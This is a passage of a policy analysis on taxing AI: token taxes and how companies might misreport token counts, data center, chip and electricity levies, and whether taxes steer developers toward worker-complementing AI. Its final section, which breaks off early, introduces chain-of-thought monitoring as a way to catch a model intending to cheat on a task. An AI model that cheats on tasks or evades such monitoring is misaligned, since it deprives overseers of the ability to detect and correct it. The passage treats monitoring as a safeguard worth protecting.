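In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a rival bill that uses a different unit and would tax technology companies to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) points out that the bill puts a price on computational processing but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data, which he calls an odd choice.

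Bytes don't depend on a tokenizer, but they have little to do with the work a model does. Ten kilobytes is about three pages of English text, and a large model uses far more computing power to process it than a small one. If the tax counts file size, a three-megabyte photograph is 300 ten-kilobyte units, the same as about 1,000 pages of text. Compressing the photograph to a tenth of its size cuts the tax by 90%.

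Irwin and colleagues accept that tokens are not a standard unit and would set separate rates for different model families and languages. They worry less about differences between tokenizers because they think a tax would encourage developers to use fewer tokens and so save energy. It might do that to some extent, but a developer could also combine common phrases into single tokens, which would reduce a fixed charge per token by more than it reduced computing.

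### Checking the count

An AI company could have reason to overstate its token use when billing customers and understate it when filing its taxes. Irwin and colleagues describe several ways to misreport token use. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so the company could report the split with the fewest tokens. It could also run a cheaper model than the one it claims to run, or leave out hidden reasoning.

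They propose that the cloud company whose servers run the model should act as the auditor, in three stages:

1. The cloud company records how many tokens pass through its servers and compares them with the number the AI company reports. This is a black-box audit, because the cloud company doesn't see how the model produces its output.
2. If that fails, the AI company pays for a standard number of tokens per request, based on average use for that kind of model and language. Norway applies a similar idea, called a norm tax, to its oil industry.
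3. If the standard amount also fails, an outside auditor examines how the model generates its output. This is a white-box audit. Companies are likely to resist it because it could expose trade secrets.

Suppose the standard is 2,000 tokens per request. A company that used 2,000 but reported 500 would owe tax on 2,000. But a company with an efficient model that really used 500 would owe the same amount unless it agreed to a white-box audit. And one that used 5,000 could report 2,000 without drawing attention, because the standard applies only when a company's report looks too low.

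Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so a tax introduced today would need white-box audits. They recommend research on watermarks that could verify the number of tokens, on estimating hidden reasoning from questions and answers, and on secure hardware that could confirm a count without revealing the text. The cloud company may also be the AI company, or belong to the same group. Irwin and colleagues say the same requirements would apply to a combined company, but it would be auditing its own sales.

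Most of this would be unnecessary for the tax they propose, which is a percentage of what the provider bills. In their example, a company that charges $1 owes 10 cents at a 10% rate. An inspector could check that from the bill, as with any sales tax, without counting tokens. The count matters for a fixed charge per token, and for tokens that nobody pays for directly. Under H.R. 10044, that means mainly free services and companies that run their own models.

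### Tokens or computing operations

A government could instead tax the arithmetic operations (FLOP) a model performs. Regulators already use this measure to decide which models are powerful enough to need closer supervision. Irwin and colleagues agree that operations may be easier to audit than tokens, but they think tokens better reflect the value of the work that AI replaces.

Their example is a model that writes 1,000 tokens of code for a website. The developer later improves the model so that it needs half as many operations to produce the same code. A tax on tokens would stay the same, but a tax on operations would fall by half, even though the website is worth as much as before and the model replaces just as much of programmers' work.

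But that is true only of a fixed charge per token. If competition cut the price of the code from $10 to $5, a 10% tax, the kind Irwin and colleagues propose, would fall from $1 to 50 cents, just as a tax on operations would. A fixed charge isn't stable either. If the next version of the model writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before the same 1,000 tokens of code, the charge could be six times as high for the same website.

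Irwin and colleagues also argue that a token tax can have different rates for different models, including versions customers have adapted. They would accept combining the two taxes, and the records of computing power could then be used to check the token counts.

### Objections to a token tax

Economists' main objection to H.R. 10044 is that it taxes something businesses use to produce other things. When the New York Times asked about this, Casar answered that AI use would grow along with unemployment, so the tax would tie the solution to the problem, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. His answer gives a reason to expect revenue when workers need help, but it doesn't address the efficiency objection. Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use to avoid taxing what businesses use in production, so their token tax, unlike Casar's, would not apply to the phone company's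 help desk. Casar's May proposal would have taxed large corporations' AI use more heavily.

Another objection is that the tax would slow the spread of AI. Casar calls this "a feature as much as a bug" because it would give workers more time to adapt. However, a 3% tax would delay only automation that is barely profitable. Slowing AI also conflicts with raising money, as it did in Gates's proposal. Gordon and Patel object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike.

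Irwin and colleagues take the effect on innovation seriously, citing research that higher taxes reduce patenting and lead inventive firms to move elsewhere. They would exempt small companies and phase the tax in only once AI profits are very large. In response to the argument that cheaper AI would spread widely and benefit everyone, as cheaper steam power did in the 19th century, they say the tax could wait until AI had transformed economic growth. But they also want governments to pass it early, before those governments come to depend on AI for revenue and lose interest in their citizens. One way to do both is to start with low rates that rise later, as H.R. 10044 does.

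The AI Daily Brief gives more weight to a fixed charge's effect on experimentation. Companies are already limiting AI to uses with a known return, such as cheaper customer support, and the newsletter argues that the charge would make them even less willing to look for new uses. Large firms could negotiate discounts or run their own models, so the charge would burden their smaller competitors more. A percentage tax discourages experiments less, because a company that runs them on cheap tokens pays little tax.

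Friedman also objects that American customers would send their requests to AI companies abroad. Irwin and colleagues would prevent this by taxing tokens where the customer is, wherever the servers are. This would also let countries without their own AI companies collect some revenue. Europe already collects VAT on digital services from foreign sellers. But the proposed audits depend on records from cloud companies, and foreign ones might not cooperate. With a 3% tax, a customer that spends $1 million a year would save at most $30,000 by switching to a foreign AI company, so customers are more likely to switch under a high fixed charge.

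Other countries that adopt the tax may face retaliation from the United States, which threatened tariffs against governments that taxed American digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the EU did with its privacy and AI laws. They expect the cost of running the tax, including a commission to update the standard token counts, to be small compared with the revenue governments could lose to automation, but they give no figures for either.

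## Taxes on data centers, chips and electricity

Utilities already meter electricity, and large data centers are hard to hide. Because every AI model needs chips and power, a tax on either would reach free chatbots and companies that run their own models, which a tax on AI sales can miss. Ramzanali lists two possible taxes on chips and ten on data centers, including charges for emissions and water.

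A data center's meter can't separate the computing done for a phone company's help desk from the computing done for its accountants, or from the hospital records and holiday photos that other customers keep there. Three proposals in Congress and a tax in force in Virginia mostly make no distinction between AI and other computing.

| Measure | What it does | Sites it covers | Test for AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
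| S. 5054 (Senator Mark Warner) | Ends bonus depreciation | Sites with at least one graphics chip, unless they have a high environmental rating | At least 20% of the site |
| Draft by Senator Ron Wyden | Ends bonus depreciation and other tax breaks, and taxes gross receipts | Most data centers, with exemptions for small ones | None |
| H.R. 10102 (Representative Andrea Salinas) | Charges 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Sites above 1 megawatt | None |
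| Virginia's tax | Charges 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until July 2028 | Data centers that don't mainly provide internet or communication services | None |

### What counts as an AI data center

U.S. Senator Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, applies to a site if at least 20% of it "is used for developing or operating artificial intelligence". In the Tax Foundation analysis *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) object that the bill doesn't explain how to measure the 20%. The choice of measure matters because AI servers use far more power than ordinary ones. Suppose a site has 150 racks of AI servers that draw 100 kilowatts each and 850 ordinary racks that draw 10 kilowatts each. AI takes up 15% of the racks but 64% of the power, so the bill would cover the site if the share is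 measured by power but not if it is measured by racks.

A site that reaches 20% loses bonus depreciation on everything in it, including ordinary storage servers. This would give companies a reason to spread AI thinly across several sites or to concentrate it in a few. The bill also defines a graphics chip as one designed to speed up image rendering, graphics and parallel computation. Some companies run AI on specialized chips that can't render images, and a site that used only those chips might keep the tax break.

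A building rated Gold or Platinum under LEED, a green-building certification scheme, keeps the deduction however much AI it runs. That may encourage cleaner buildings, but it is unrelated to jobs. The bill addresses workers through its spending, as Warner would put the revenue into a fund for workforce transitions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026)).

Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, with a range of $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion. The range is wide partly because they don't know whether 35% or 70% of data centers would meet the AI test. Most of the money would come from collecting tax earlier, because companies would have to postpone deductions. By 2034 companies would be taking those deductions, and the government would collect less each year than under current law.

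Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, avoids the 20% problem by covering data centers in general. The committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (August 2026) would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators that don't serve the largest cloud companies, and small in-house IT departments of businesses that don't sell AI or cloud services. For all but the largest companies, it would also exempt the share of a site's equipment that dates from before 2024. Age is a rough substitute for an AI test because most recent construction is for AI, but the tax would also cover a new data center for streaming films and might miss an old one converted to AI.

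In October, Wyden released draft legislation that would also end research credits for data centers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) had suggested examining those credits and wanted a federal tax on data centers' energy use.

### Revenue from a one-cent tax

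Salinas's bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has the simplest definition. A data center is any facility that mainly contains equipment to process, store or transmit digital information and can draw more than 1 megawatt. That includes bitcoin mines and bank computer centers. The tax applies to grid power and power generated on site.

Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year "based on current data center electricity use nationwide", according to her office's *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026). At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated for 2023, so the forecast seems to be three years out of date. The laboratory expected use to reach 325 to 580 billion kilowatt-hours by 2028, which would raise $3.25 billion to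 $5.8 billion before excluding sites below 1 megawatt. The revenue would fund conservation, housing, toxic waste cleanup, highways and energy loans, and none would be set aside for displaced workers.

Virginia has had a similar tax since July 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) applies to facilities that centralize the storage, management and processing of digital data. In *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig infers from the exemption for internet and communication services that lawmakers were mainly targeting AI, but the same rate applies to ordinary cloud storage. The firm also finds it surprising that the tax covers wind and solar power that a data center generates for itself.

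The state expects to raise $600 million a year, which would require taxing about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Kutner reported in *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026) that officials were "optimistic" about reaching that total after the first collection. But the first payment was supposed to cover July 1 to September 1 (National Law Review (2026)), and two months at the expected pace would have produced $100 million rather than $25 million. Late payments may explain some of the gap.

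If the tax raises more than $600 million in a year, the state refunds the excess to data centers in proportion to their electricity use, so the industry's total payment is fixed above that point. If its use doubled to 110 billion kilowatt-hours, the tax would effectively fall to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. A corrective tax would rise with use if the strain on the grid did. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that Virginia could gain an interest in having more data centers built, though the cap limits how much this tax can add to that interest.

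### How much the taxes would add to the cost of AI

Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would come to $2.40 for a million such requests. Longer tasks use much more electricity, but the tax would still be small compared with the price. Suppose the contractor that answers the phone company's emails uses 10 watt-hours for each reply, about 40 times Google's figure. The tax would add a hundredth of a cent to the 5 cents it pays for the model, or 0.2%. To make human agents cheaper again, the tax would have to be about $445 per kilowatt-hour.

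The table compares the proposals' effects on a single hypothetical AI chip that costs $30,000, draws 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling, and runs constantly for five years while its owner rents it out for $2 an hour. For the Wyden draft, whose rate is "low single-digit" in the August paper, the table uses 3%. The other assumptions are that Virginia renews its tax and that companies without bonus depreciation spread the deduction over five years, which costs them interest at 5%.

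| Measure | Added cost over five years | Share of rental income |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5054 | About $570 | 0.65% |
| Wyden draft | About $3,200 | 3.65% |
| H.R. 10102 | $657 | 0.75% |
| Virginia's tax | $723 | 0.83% |

The Wyden draft would cost the most because it taxes what a chip earns rather than what it uses. Like Casar's revenue tax, it could also take a large part of a low-margin company's profit. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4% tax on gross receipts can equal 40% of net income, or 200% for a company with very high expenses.

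An electricity charge is better suited to harms that come from electricity use. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November 2026, would make large data centers pay for their power and for the grid upgrades they need. Senator Martin Heinrich's office expects them to pay about $35 billion more toward transmission costs over a decade than under current policy (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). That is roughly twice what Salinas's tax would raise, according to the proposal's own forecast. The act would also require utilities to report their sales to data centers separately, which would provide much of the data needed for a future electricity tax.

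### Taxing chips instead of power

A tax on chips could raise more per unit of computing than a tax on electricity, and it would not require a meter. A 10% tax on the $30,000 chip would collect $3,000 at purchase, as much as 23 years of Salinas's tax on its electricity. The tax would be easiest to collect from importers and bulk buyers. Chipmakers might absorb part of it while chips are scarce and profits are high, but buyers would probably bear more of it once supply caught up.

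A tax on electricity encourages companies to replace old chips with more efficient ones, while a tax on new chips encourages them to keep old ones longer and leave fewer idle, even if that uses more power. Like a tax on arithmetic operations, neither tax follows job losses closely, because the tax on each automated task, such as replying to an email, falls as the technology becomes more efficient.

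Chip taxes also need to define which chips they cover. A tax on all graphics chips would include those in game consoles and film studios, while a tax on powerful chips would need a threshold. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia stayed within the limits by designing versions with slower connections between chips. A tax threshold could similarly lead chipmakers to design chips that fall below it, if the tax were high enough to justify a new design.

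Economists disagree about whether such a tax is worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood advise against it for now. In Growiec and colleagues' model, however, it reduces inequality for longer than a tax on AI software does.

### Smaller sites and private data centers

Salinas's threshold gives companies a reason to build slightly smaller sites. A site that can draw 1 megawatt pays nothing, while one that runs constantly at 1.1 megawatts owes about $96,000 a year. The bill doesn't specify whether two neighboring buildings count as one facility, so a company near the limit might split its equipment between them.

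Large AI companies would gain little by splitting their data centers into smaller sites. Techstrong IT calculates that a 100-megawatt data center would owe about $8.76 million a year. To avoid the tax, its owner would need at least 100 separate sites, each with its own building, power connection and security. Training a large model also usually requires thousands of closely connected chips, and a 1-megawatt site could run fewer than 700 of the chips in the example.

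A company that generates its own power would still owe the electricity taxes, although the tax office would have to rely on the company's meter instead of a utility's bill. Private data centers are a bigger problem for a tax on receipts. If an AI company runs its chatbot in its own data center, no one pays the data center for the computing. Wyden's August paper proposes estimating a minimum level of receipts from the site's costs plus a profit margin. If those costs were $1 billion and the margin 20%, a 3% tax would be at least $36 million. Wages count as costs, so a company that hired more technicians could owe more tax.

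The minimum would apply to operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to sites that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data center services. A bank that built a $5 billion data center for its own AI would fall below the first threshold. If it sold no computing, it would also have no receipts to tax, whereas a bank that rented the same computing would probably pay part of its supplier's tax.

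### Would data centers move?

Companies move computing between states to save tax. In 2009 Microsoft moved its new Azure cloud service out of a data center in Quincy, Washington, citing a change in local tax law. The next year, Washington exempted data centers in rural counties from some sales tax. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* reports that between 38 and 40 states now offer exemptions. Washington's governor, however, wants the state to end its last exemption.

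Virginia taxes data centers' electricity but exempts their equipment from sales tax. The exemption is worth nearly $2 billion a year, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, more than three times what the state hopes to collect from the new electricity tax. A company that buys $2 billion of chips, roughly enough for a 100-megawatt site, saves $106 million at the standard 5.3% rate. That would pay the site's electricity tax for 11 years, so the new tax alone is unlikely to drive many companies out. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that each dollar of revenue the state gave up through the exemption brought back about 48 cents (Holland & Knight (2026)), which suggests that the exemption attracts investment, but at a substantial net cost.

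Data centers could not avoid a federal tax by moving to another state. *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wants to charge data centers a federal tax equal to all the state and local incentives they receive. That would make it pointless for states to compete with tax breaks. A narrower House bill would limit tax breaks for data center development, according to *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (Office of Congressman Chris Pappas, 2026).

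Companies could still build abroad. Lautz and colleagues warn that Warner's and Wyden's proposals might drive data centers and other AI investment overseas, but they don't estimate how many data centers would leave. In their model, Warner's bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also thinks blocking data centers would send the business overseas. Yet Lincicome wants to end subsidies for data centers, and predicts that demand is strong enough for companies to build them without the money. If he is right, a tax of less than 1% of a chip's rental income probably wouldn't drive many overseas either. A 10% tax on chips or a high charge on receipts would give companies a stronger reason to build abroad.

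Wyden's staff haven't settled how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers, and note that barriers other than tax may keep companies from moving abroad. For data centers in orbit, they would tax services to US customers and, if an operator claimed to be foreign, withhold the tax from its customers' payments. The same method could work for a data center in Canada. Without it, the phone company could avoid the tax by using a Canadian data center to answer its emails, with the same effect on its help desk.

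## Would the taxes favor AI that complements workers?

A tax can change which machines companies buy within a year or two, as South Korea's smaller tax credit seems to have done. Changing what developers invent takes longer. ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi-Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026) warns that taxing robots could stifle innovation, but the Korean evidence covers robot purchases, not inventions. We would need to know how a tax changes the profit developers expect from tools for accountants and from replacements for help desk agents to predict whether it would lead them to build the tools instead.

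### How a tax can redirect research

In the theory of directed technical change, a developer with a limited number of researchers assigns them to whichever product promises the most profit, which depends on how many customers would buy it and how much they would pay. A tax on customers who replace workers reduces both for products that automate work, even if the developer itself isn't taxed. Research then moves to products that assist workers, if those products are untaxed and were already nearly as profitable.

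Suppose a developer has one research team and two possible products, one that replaces help desk agents and one that assists accountants. Each would bring in $100 million over its lifetime, but the assistant would cost $5 million more to develop and run. The table shows the profit from each product if the developer bears the whole tax.

| Tax | Replaces agents | Assists accountants | What the developer builds |
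|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $35 million | Replacement |
| 10% of all AI sales | $30 million | $25 million | Replacement |
| 10% of sales of AI that replaces workers | $30 million | $35 million | Assistant |

The general tax takes $10 million from either product, so it doesn't change the developer's choice. But it could push the developer toward replacement if the assistant had higher sales. Without a tax, the developer would build the assistant if it earned $42 million on sales of $200 million. A 10% general tax would cut that profit to $22 million, below the $30 million the replacement would earn after the tax.

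The targeted tax works only if the developer expects it to last. If the products sold evenly over ten years and the tax ended after two, the tax on the replacement product would total only $2 million, and the developer would still build that product. A tax that the next Congress might repeal, or whose rate depends on future unemployment, would also have less influence on research.

### Evidence from patents

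No government has taxed AI long enough to show how research responds. The closest evidence comes from patents for machinery and cars.

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, studied whether machine makers invent more automation when their customers' workers become more expensive. They searched European patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", identified the technology categories where these terms were most common, and counted patents in those categories worldwide. The sample covers 3,236 firms that filed such patents between 1997 and 2011, and wages in 41 countries. They estimated the wages that each firm's customers paid from where the firm had sought patents before 1995. If a firm had half its market in Germany and German wages rose by 4%, the estimated wages its customers paid would rise by about 2%.

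A 1% rise in low-skill wages led to 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later. Higher wages for college graduates had the opposite effect, which fits other evidence that automated machinery needs skilled people to work with it. Wages mostly had no clear effect on the same firms' other machinery patents, so they changed the kind of machinery the firms invented, not just the amount.

The study doesn't cover taxes, but it allows a rough guess. If a seller can charge as much as its machine saves in wages, a 5% tax on the sale leaves it with about 5% less, just as a 5% fall in wages would. The estimates would then imply 10% to 25% fewer automation patents. This reasoning fails when competition keeps the price far below the savings. The model that drafts the contractor's email replies costs 5 cents per reply and saves $4.50 of labor, so customers would pay a 5% tax and order as much as before.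 The guess is also limited because the study covers physical machines and mostly low-skill work. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* calls for further work on how high-skill wages affect newer technologies such as AI.

Fuel prices have steered invention too. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) followed 3,412 car-industry firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. When fuel prices in their markets, including tax, were 10% higher, they filed about 10% more patents for clean vehicles (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and about 6% fewer for combustion engines. A firm with 10% more clean patents to build on filed about 3% more new ones, and firms with a history of combustion research tended to continue it. In a simulation, fuel prices had to rise permanently by 40% for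 clean patents to overtake combustion patents within 15 years. If AI developers' expertise is mostly in replacing workers, a small tax may not redirect them.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied car patents from 2000 to 2016 and found that emission standards spurred clean inventions most reliably. Fuel taxes also seemed to matter, but the pre-tax price of fuel did not, perhaps because inventors can predict taxes better than oil prices. They found no sign that standards or fuel taxes reduced research on combustion engines.

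Electric cars burn no gasoline, so a fuel tax spares them without anyone having to define a clean car, but a token tax doesn't distinguish the help desk from the accountants, since both use tokens. Many AI products also resemble what Aghion and colleagues call "grey" inventions, which make combustion engines more efficient. Higher fuel prices encourage drivers to save fuel but also to give up combustion engines, and the net effect on grey patents was unclear. An AI tool that makes each accountant more productive while reducing the number of accountants is similarly hard to classify as complementing or replacing workers.

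### The case for steering

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that governments should nonetheless try to influence what developers build. They distinguish technologies that:

- make workers better at their existing tasks
- make machines better at tasks they already do
- give workers' tasks to machines
- let less expert workers do experts' tasks
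- create new tasks for people.

They think only new tasks reliably make human expertise more valuable. Two of their three hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance illustrate the difference. One uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through every step, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics. The other recommends tests to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and generates realistic faults to practice on. Both tools still need a person to do the work, but only the second makes a mechanic's training more valuable.

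They give several reasons why the market may produce too few such assistants. One is that firms can gain from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a mechanic earns $30 an hour because of specialized knowledge, but their work would be worth only $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same job for $25. If the firm switches to the machine, it saves $5 and the mechanic loses $10, while the economy spends $25 to free up $20 worth of work. A tax of more than 20% on the machine would make the switch unprofitable. They cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

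Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. Leading AI companies know how to build and sell it, and start-ups make what those companies might buy. Many researchers also aim for artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much development goes into automation. They also expect AI to work better as a collaborator than alone, partly because it makes too many mistakes to act without people, but this reason weakens as models improve.

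Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) conclude in *Steering Technological Progress* that as technology reduces the value of labor, the benefits of steering first grow, but beyond a certain point they decline and the government should rely more on redistribution. Their criteria for a worker-friendly invention include both whether it complements labor and the relative income of the workers it affects, so a tool for cleaners could rank above an equally productive one for surgeons. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, human work becomes replaceable everywhere once AI can do every essential task. A tax could then do little to shift research toward AI that complements workers.

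### The case against

Gans finds a contradiction in the idea of pro-worker AI. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same expertise makes it less scarce. Education also makes skills less scarce, yet hardly anyone considers universal literacy bad for workers.

Suppose there are 20 bookkeepers and 10 accountants, and a tool lets the bookkeepers do work that previously required an accountant. The bookkeepers' pay rises from $25 to $30 an hour, and the accountants' pay falls from $50 to $38. Two thirds of the workers gain, but the combined pay of all 30 falls by $20 an hour. A government would welcome the tool if it wanted to help the lower-paid, but not if it wanted to increase total pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recognize such mixed effects and expect conflicts over, for example, nurse practitioners who use AI to do doctors' tasks.

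Gans also argues that nobody can reliably predict how a technology will affect jobs. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) makes the same objection, arguing that these effects depend on millions of business decisions that officials in Washington can't plan. Korinek clearly defines progress as labor-using if it raises wages, but a tax office could apply that definition only after wages had changed. Gans would start by asking what cost or benefit the market fails to price, as governments did with pollution. The mechanic's inflated wage is one answer, though a tax office would have trouble finding such cases.

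A general-purpose model's effect on workers is harder to predict because its customers decide what it does. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reports classify samples of conversations with its Claude models by whether people delegate a task or work through it with the model. Delegation, which Anthropic calls automation, accounted for 43% of conversations in the February 2025 report, 49% in the September 2025 report and 45% in the January 2026 report. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, it was 77% in the September 2025 report.

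A tax based on these shares would have changed several times in a year, even though customers regard the product as the same. The shares are also a poor measure of the effect on jobs. Someone who delegates a translation may never have hired a translator, while an accountant who works closely with the model may be doing a former colleague's work. It is hard to judge whether even a single tool complements workers. Almost 80% of US patent examiners had used AI search features by June 2024, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson only tentatively call these features pro-worker. If the features just speed up existing searches, they may save labor without making examiners' expertise more valuable.

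### Comparing the taxes

The next table applies the theory of directed technical change to the taxes in earlier sections. Its entries are inferences, since no study has measured how any of these taxes affects AI research.

| Tax | Does it favor assistance over replacement? | Where it would push developers |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Only among physical machines, if assisting robots are exempt | From robots to software |
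| AI services for consumers | In a few markets | Toward products for businesses |
| Percentage of AI revenue | No | Toward products with high profit margins |
| Fixed charge per token | Not reliably | Toward products that process less text |
| Chips or electricity | Not reliably | Toward products that need less computing |
| Layoffs | Yes, but with large gaps | Toward products that let firms hire less |
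| Equal taxes on labor and capital | Slightly | Toward products that people use in their work |

A robot tax would push research toward untaxed software, including software that eliminates the same warehouse jobs.

A separate tax on consumers' AI use could help some workers. Families would pay it on an AI tutor, while a human tutor who bought an AI tool as a business would be exempt. Developers would then have a reason to build tools for human tutors. But the business exemption would also cover most AI that replaces workers, including the phone company's.

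H.R. 10044 would mostly be a general tax on AI revenue, like the one in the two-product example. Its clause on open-weight models spares companies that run a model themselves to assist their staff, but the tax rate is 2% or 3%, so the saving is probably too small to influence what developers build.

A fixed charge per token could discourage AI that assists people, because working with a person often takes several drafts. Suppose a model reads a 10,000-token set of accounts and writes a 1,000-token reconciliation. If it does this once with nobody involved, it processes 11,000 tokens. If an accountant asks for four revisions and the model rereads the accounts and its earlier drafts each time, it processes 65,000, so the tax is about six times as high. But an automated system that works alone for hours could easily use more tokens than that. Taxes on chips and electricity would have similarly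 haphazard effects.

A charge on layoffs comes closest to the targeted tax in the example, but it would have to be high. If the contractor's agents each work 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, dismissing 90 of them saves about $5.4 million a year in wages. A one-time charge of $10,000 per layoff would cost $900,000, or two months of savings. Developers would still profit from selling to the contractor. They might also advertise software that lets a company grow without hiring, which would avoid the charge.

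Equal taxes on labor and capital would not single out any kind of AI, but they could still affect research by changing what customers want. Suppose a company is undecided between replacing a clerk who earns $50,000 a year and buying the clerk an AI assistant. If the government abolished the employer's payroll tax, keeping the clerk would cost $3,825 less a year. The assistant's developer could charge up to that much more and still win the sale. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recommend equal taxes partly for this reason.

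There is some evidence that making labor cheaper discourages automation inventions. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms lowered labor costs by reducing or removing social contributions on low-paid jobs, cutting long-term unemployment benefits and deregulating temporary work, among other changes. Hémous and colleagues found that foreign firms with more of their market in Germany then produced fewer automation inventions, both in absolute terms and relative to their other machinery inventions. The study can't separate the effects of these changes, and many workers would not consider lower benefits an improvement.

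### Exempting AI that assists people

Lawmakers could try to target the tax by exempting AI that assists workers. The legal tests of human involvement in Europe and Washington State suggest how developers would respond. Suppose the contractor charges $1 per email reply, and a 10% tax applies unless a person takes part in each reply. Someone who earns $30 an hour and spends three seconds clicking "approve" costs 2.5 cents per reply, so adding the click saves the contractor 7.5 cents. That person could approve 1,200 replies an hour without using any skill, and developers would compete to build screens that make approval even faster.

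The government could require more human involvement, but then the exemption would give the contractor little reason to add it. Avoiding a 10-cent tax saves only enough to cover 12 seconds of a $30-an-hour worker's time. If the law required a full minute, which costs 50 cents, the contractor would pay the tax unless it already wanted a person to check each reply. A higher tax would cover more human time but wouldn't guarantee that the time was useful.

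An exemption could instead depend on results, such as whether a company's total payroll had fallen since it adopted AI. Results would be easier to audit than a user's intentions. But the exemption would also reward companies that were growing for other reasons, penalize those that had lost customers, and ignore jobs that disappeared at competitors.

A law could also exempt tools designed for particular occupations, such as nursing or electrical work. Developers would then have a clear reason to build for those workers, and officials could check which occupation a specialized product served. But they would have to choose the occupations in advance, and the developer of a general-purpose model would either not qualify for the exemption or claim it for every use.

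### Subsidies and public purchasing

A government could subsidize AI that complements workers instead of taxing AI that replaces them. In the two-product example, a $6 million grant would raise the assistant's profit to $41 million, just enough for the developer to choose it. But developers who already planned to build assistants would apply too. If four of these developers received grants for every one that changed its plans, the government would spend $30 million per changed plan. Developers would also have a reason to describe replacement products as assistants.

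Evidence from the car industry suggests that a subsidy's effect depends on exactly what it funds. Aghion and colleagues found no clear effect of public research funding on patents for clean cars. The funding was associated with more patents for efficient combustion engines, probably because most of the money was for energy efficiency. A fund for "AI that helps workers" might similarly produce tools that make existing tasks faster without creating new ones.

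Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest directing some federal AI research funding, which was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, to studying how people and AI can work well together. This is hard, since some combinations perform worse than either the person or the AI alone. They also suggest competitive prizes, which would let officials choose a goal without choosing the technology in advance.

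They see the most potential in health care and education, where the government already pays for much of the work. Public insurance programs covered $2.1 trillion of US health spending in 2023, and public money pays for 92% of school spending. For instance, Medicare could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. Public money has changed technology in these sectors before. About 10% of US hospitals had electronic health records before a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, and nearly all had them within a decade.

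A school district that buys an AI tool has to define only what it wants from that tool. It could ask for software that identifies which students are stuck and suggests exercises to the teacher, then test whether students learn more and whether teachers keep using it. Gans doubts that anyone can be sure such a tool would help teachers, because it might also let less qualified people do the job. A district short of money has the same reason as any company to save on salaries, so if the aim is to preserve teaching posts or pay, the contract would need to protect them.

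## Would the taxes favor AI that is easier to control?

A tax that favored AI that makes workers more valuable wouldn't necessarily favor AI that people can control. A tool can make teachers more valuable and still be hard for their school to inspect, correct or switch off. Faivre and Cen survey earlier research on robot and AI taxes, which covers wages, inequality, public revenue and employment. They mention no study that measures how a tax affects oversight. For now, we can only infer the effects on oversight from prices and from technical research on how people supervise AI.

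### The price of visible reasoning

Many models write out their intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. People or a second model can read it for signs of trouble, such as an intention to cheat on a task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that current models need to write down their steps to solve hard enough problems, and that by default they do so in language people can follow. The paper describes monitoring this text as an imperfect safeguard, but one worth protecting.

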